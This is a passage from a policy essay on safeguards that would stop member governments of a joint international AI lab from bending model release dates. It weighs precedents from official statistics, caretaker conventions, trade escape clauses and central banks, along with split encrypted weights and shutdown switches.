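Britain also limits how early ministers can see the figures. DSIT, the government's science and technology department, allows access no more than 24 hours before publication and lists the job titles of everyone who had it. These people may not use their early access for political advantage or to change the publication date, and the chief statistician can withdraw it if they do.

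Even one day's early access to official figures can be valuable. When Britain's main statistics office ended early access for officials in 2017, more than 100 people could see some of its figures a day before publication. *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) compares currency trading before and after the change. While officials still had access, about 42% of the total price movement for three important announcements came before publication, mostly in the last half hour. This early movement fell significantly once officials lost their access. The comparison is good evidence that early access is hard to police, although it can't identify who leaked or traded and doesn't test whether fixed release dates reduce political interference.

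The Cabinet Office decided in its *Review of pre-release access to official statistics* to keep early access for ministers, and departments such as DSIT still allow it.

A joint lab couldn't copy the whole system. A statistics office knows in January that it will have unemployment figures in February, but a lab doesn't know a year ahead when a model will be safe. If it promised a date anyway, its managers might come under the kind of schedule pressure that contributed to the *Challenger* accident. The lab could more safely fix the interval between approval and release, for example by releasing each system four weeks after the safety board finds that the system has met the criteria. A government could then move the date only by influencing that finding, which is harder to do in public.

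A US president can get round such rules. CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official release on Friday* reports that in January 2026 the president published confidential employment figures the evening before their release. The White House called the disclosure inadvertent. Erica Groshen, a former head of the agency that compiles the figures, said that the law allows fines and jail for such disclosures but that past offenders had usually been punished lightly.

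Five months earlier Trump had fired the agency's head, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that the agency had rigged its figures. In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply after the firing. They estimate that public trust in the agency's figures is worth about $25 for every dollar of its budget, though only as a rough calculation from a single event. The firing did not move a publication date, but a leader who can fire an official over unwelcome figures could also do so over the timing of their release.

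### Caretaker rules

Britain and Australia restrict what a government may do just before an election. In Australia the caretaker period begins when the House of Representatives is dissolved and lasts until the result is clear or a new government takes office. During that time the government avoids major policy decisions, important appointments and large contracts that would bind its successor. It also tries to postpone major international negotiations or attend only as an observer. If a decision can't wait, ministers usually consult the opposition. Britain's rules are similar but give ministers more discretion.

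At a joint lab, the same idea could stop a government from asking for a new release date during an election campaign. This would weaken only the electoral motive. It would also cover only the last few weeks before a vote, whereas the European budget studies found extra spending a year or more ahead.

A government can also act just before the restrictions begin. In September 2014, about five weeks before the caretaker period for a state election, the government of Victoria in Australia signed a contract for a large road project in Melbourne called East West Link. The opposition had said it would not build the road. It won the election and canceled the project, at a cost to taxpayers of more than A$1.1 billion. If a joint lab published a model's weights just before restrictions began, its partners could not reverse the release.

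Governments can even use caretaker rules as an excuse to block a decision. In April 2017 the British government cited pre-election restrictions when it asked the High Court to let it delay publishing an air pollution plan until after the June general election. The court refused because the restrictions were only a convention and could not override an order to publish the plan.

The lab would therefore have to choose carefully what to freeze. If each election stopped all releases for six weeks, the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal would halt releases about 23% of the time, assuming four-year terms and unrelated election dates. If the rule stopped only the campaigning government from proposing a change to the release schedule, the lab could keep to that schedule, though the government might still ask an ally to propose one.

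### Published reasons and dissents

The lab could require written reasons from any member that wanted a different date, and publish them with the test results and any objections. Voters could then find out if an impressive launch had skipped two months of testing.

The best evidence that publication might hold governments to an agreed process comes from budgets. Alt and Lassen (2006), in *Transparency, Political Polarization, and Political Budget Cycles in OECD Countries*, scored 19 rich countries on how openly they prepared their budgets. During the 1990s, deficits in the less open countries grew in election years by roughly half a percent of GDP or more, while the more open countries had no detectable election cycle. *Does transparency mitigate the political budget cycle?* studied 133 countries from 1970 to 2014 and also concluded that transparency reduces the cycle. Countries with open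 budgets may differ in other ways, such as having stronger parliaments, so publication alone might achieve less than these comparisons suggest.

Publishing everything could expose the lab's staff and national delegates to pressure. The European Central Bank publishes accounts of its interest rate meetings without revealing how each member voted, partly to protect national central bankers from their own governments. Given the threats against delegates at the shipping talks, a joint lab might also keep individual votes out of the published accounts of its safety board's meetings, while still publishing what governments had asked for. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a formal channel for technical staff who disagree on safety, in which someone else argues their case so they can stay anonymous. The channel would have to resolve disagreements as well as record them.

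Governments may stop writing things down if they expect the records to be published. Steven Hatfill, a White House adviser, wanted the FDA to reauthorize an unproven COVID-19 drug in 2020. According to the Select Subcommittee, Hatfill advised a colleague and an outside ally to "talk on the phone rather than email" about a petition aimed at the agency. A lab could require its staff to log every conversation with a member government about a release date, but this rule would depend on staff reporting the governments that fund the lab.

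### Escape clauses

Some governments will break a strict rule when the pressure at home is strong enough. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Rosendorff and Milner explain why trade agreements include escape clauses, which let members depart from the rules temporarily. In their model, governments can't predict how hard their own industries will press them for protection. If an agreement has no escape clause, a government under extreme pressure breaks it, and the agreement may then collapse. The clause lets that government accept a penalty, depart from the rules for a while and then return to them.

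The price of using the clause has to be high enough that governments don't use it routinely, but lower than what they would lose by leaving. In the invented example, the other members lose around 4 units if the launch is at month 5, about two months early, and 18 if it is at month 3, about four months early. The price should therefore more than quadruple when a government brings the launch forward by about four months instead of two.

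The timing of a penalty also matters. President George W. Bush used a trade escape clause to impose tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel in March 2002, eight months before congressional elections in which steel-producing states were important. World Trade Organization judges found the tariffs illegal in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports. The threat worked, but Bush didn't lift the tariffs until that December, a year after the election. A joint lab would need to impose any penalty on a government before changing a deployment date for it.

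Cash penalties may also be a weak deterrent, because taxpayers would pay them while ministers benefited from the launch. Losing early access to the next system, or votes on the next release, might hurt a government more. None of these penalties would deter a government that believed a release would decide a war.

Escape clauses are better suited to members that want to block a deployment than to members that want to push one through early. A member could pay to keep a hosted service out of its own market for a year without anyone having to win an argument about safety. An early release of open weights can't be temporary, so the clause should exclude it.

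### Secure money and staff

Abecassis and colleagues warn the founders of a joint lab against short-term funding, which would give an outvoted member frequent chances to retaliate. The World Health Organization has long had a similar problem. For years, fixed dues supplied less than a fifth of its income, and donors chose how it could spend most of the rest. Members of a lab could instead pay for several years in advance, preferably for longer than most governments' terms. EFAI's private partners and governments have made five-year commitments, but these are easier to withdraw than money already paid.

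Staff need similar protection. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and can't be reappointed, so no government can offer them a second term. But a fixed term helps only if it is hard to dismiss the person early. McEntarfer was dismissed about a year and a half into a four-year term. At a joint lab, dismissing the director or the head of testing could require a larger majority than releasing a model.

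The lab should also hire most of its staff directly rather than borrow them from member governments. The United Nations Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but for decades the Soviet Union sent its citizens to the UN on temporary loan and expected them back. An official who will soon return to a national ministry has reason to act in that ministry's interest.

These protections help somewhat against all four motives, because informal influence can serve any of them. But a government could still withhold chips or electricity, and Lall's comparison of international organizations showed that formal independence doesn't guarantee that staff are independent in practice.

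### Changing what members stand to gain

Procedures make it harder to act on a private motive. The founders could also weaken the motive itself.

#### Pooled profits

If the lab's income goes into a common fund, a member has less reason to rush a release so that its own companies can sell the system first. Forethought proposes dividing profits in proportion to investment, with a share for countries in good standing.

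Pooling aligns members' preferred dates only if each member's share of the gains matches its share of the risk. In the invented example, a member that received 5% of the gains but bore 10% of the accident losses would want to wait until month 10.4 instead of 6.9. Sharing profits in proportion to investment could therefore make rich members want to deploy earlier than small ones.

Intelsat paid its members returns in proportion to their investment, but the United States still tried to restrict Europe's Symphonie satellites. Sharing returns did not remove American companies' interest in Intelsat's contracts, most of which they won. A lab that shared its profits but bought nearly all its chips and data centers from one country would leave that country with a similar stake of its own.

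#### Equal access dates

Members could agree that none of their ministries, armed forces or companies may use a system before the others. This would weaken the economic and military motives for early internal use. It would also discourage a member from blocking public release while its own agencies used the system, because the delay would apply to those agencies too.

Abecassis and colleagues propose something close to this, guaranteed cheap access for members' industries, but they don't specify a common date. The British trading evidence suggests how much people will exploit even a few hours' advantage. Even with a common date, members would not benefit equally, since a country with more computers and AI companies could put the same model to use much faster. The host might also see the model through staff who worked on it.

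#### Paying those who lose

Compensation addresses the protective motive most directly. In the invented example, the member with the threatened industry gained 0.8 units by delaying release from month 6.9 to month 10.4, while the other members lost 9. They could have paid it 1 unit to accept the earlier date and still been far better off.

Germany did something similar on a large scale in 2020, when it passed a law to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. The law came with up to €40 billion for coal regions and about €4.35 billion for companies running brown coal plants. The money helped win support, but the affected regions also got up to 18 years to adjust, so compensation may shorten a delay without removing it.

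Workers also have to believe that the payments will continue. Since 1962, the United States has had a program for workers who lose their jobs to imports, but Congress let the program's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022. Accountants who know this might prefer blocking an AI system now to relying on a promise of help later. A lab could put the money in a separate fund before releasing the system. It would also need an independent estimate of the losses, because a government that expects payment has a reason to exaggerate them.

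Compensation would do little for groups that fear losing power more than income.

### Split weights and shutdown switches

Forethought's physical measures are meant to guard against a member that ignores the rules altogether, especially the United States. Each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted weights, so at least six would have to agree to decrypt a model.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method of dividing a secret key among several holders so that only a set number of them together can recover it. In the simplest case, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one alone can't tell where it crosses. More complicated curves need more points, so with the right curve, any six of nine founders could recover the key, while five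 would learn nothing about it.

The method works in practice for smaller secrets. Since 2010, the organization that coordinates the internet's address system has divided the means of recovering its main security key among seven people, any five of whom can restore it. Nobody has used the method to divide an AI model among governments, and Forethought proposes the measure only "if technically feasible".

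Splitting the weights would correct one weakness in Forethought's draft treaty, which might let the United States approve a release alone. The United States would hold only one of nine parts of the key, so it would need five other founders to decrypt the model. However, six of the other eight founders could decrypt the model without American consent, even though they would lack the votes to deploy it.

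The main technical weakness of split weights is that a computer has to decrypt a model to run it. Once the founders have decrypted the model in an American data center, the host might be able to copy it unless the chips also keep their memory encrypted. Split weights therefore protect a stored model much better than one in use. They also let any four founders block a release by withholding their parts, whatever the safety board has found. If the lab needed the key again after each update or restart, the same four could block the model each time.

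#### Computers in several countries

If the American government seized the half of the lab's computers on its territory, the other founders could still run the model on the other half, provided that six of them agreed to decrypt it. Spreading that half widely would also limit each host's power, since a host could switch off only its own site.

The American half would still be large enough for the United States to delay a training run that needed most of the lab's computers.

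#### The switches

Forethought intends the founders' shutdown switches to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centers after the lab builds AGI.

A switch could work in two ways. It could send a signal to shut down a data center, but a host that had seized the building might cut the cable carrying it. Or the data center could run only while it received regular permission from the founders, so that cutting the cable would shut it down. The second design is much harder for a host to defeat, but a broken connection, a cyberattack or one angry government could stop a service that hospitals depended on.

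The risk that a shutdown switch will be misused grows with the number of governments that can use it. If each of nine founders independently had a 3% chance in a given year of using it for a bad reason, the chance that at least one would do so is about 24%. The founders could limit misuse by letting any one government stop a system for three days but requiring four to keep it off longer. A government could then respond to an emergency immediately, but one trying to protect an industry would need the support of three others after three days.

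Nuclear weapons provide the closest precedent for shared physical control. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted American Thor missiles that neither country could launch alone, because a British and an American officer each held one of the two keys. Both governments wanted this veto over a weapon they hoped never to use. A joint lab's members would want to use most of what they built, so the same veto would be a much greater drawback for them.

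### Which safeguards weaken which motives?

In the table, "worse" means that a safeguard gives a government with that motive a new way to block a release. "Tested" means tested in other fields, since no joint lab has tried any of these measures on the release of a frontier system.

| Safeguard | Electoral | Economic | Military | Protective | Tested or only proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria agreed in advance | Weakens | Partly | Little | Partly | Tested: American vaccines |
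| Fixed calendar and limits on early access | Weakens | Partly | Little | Little | Tested: official statistics |
| Caretaker rules | Partly | No | No | No | Tested: Britain and Australia |
| Published reasons and dissents | Weakens | Partly | Little | Partly | Tested: national budgets |
| Escape clause with a price | Only if paid first | Partly | No | Weakens | Tested: trade |
| Secure money and staff | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Tested: central banks and international organizations, with mixed results |
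| Pooled profits | No | Weakens | No | Little | Tested: Intelsat |
| Equal access dates | Little | Weakens | Partly | Little | Only proposed |
| Compensation for industries | Little | No | No | Weakens | Tested: German coal |
| Split weights | Stops a lone push; worse for blocks by four | Stops a lone push | Stops a lone push | Worse | Split keys tested; split AI models only proposed |
| Computers in several countries | Little | Partly | Partly | Worse | Only proposed as a check on governments |
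| Shutdown switches | Worse | Little | Partly | Worse | Only proposed; shared missile keys are the nearest test |
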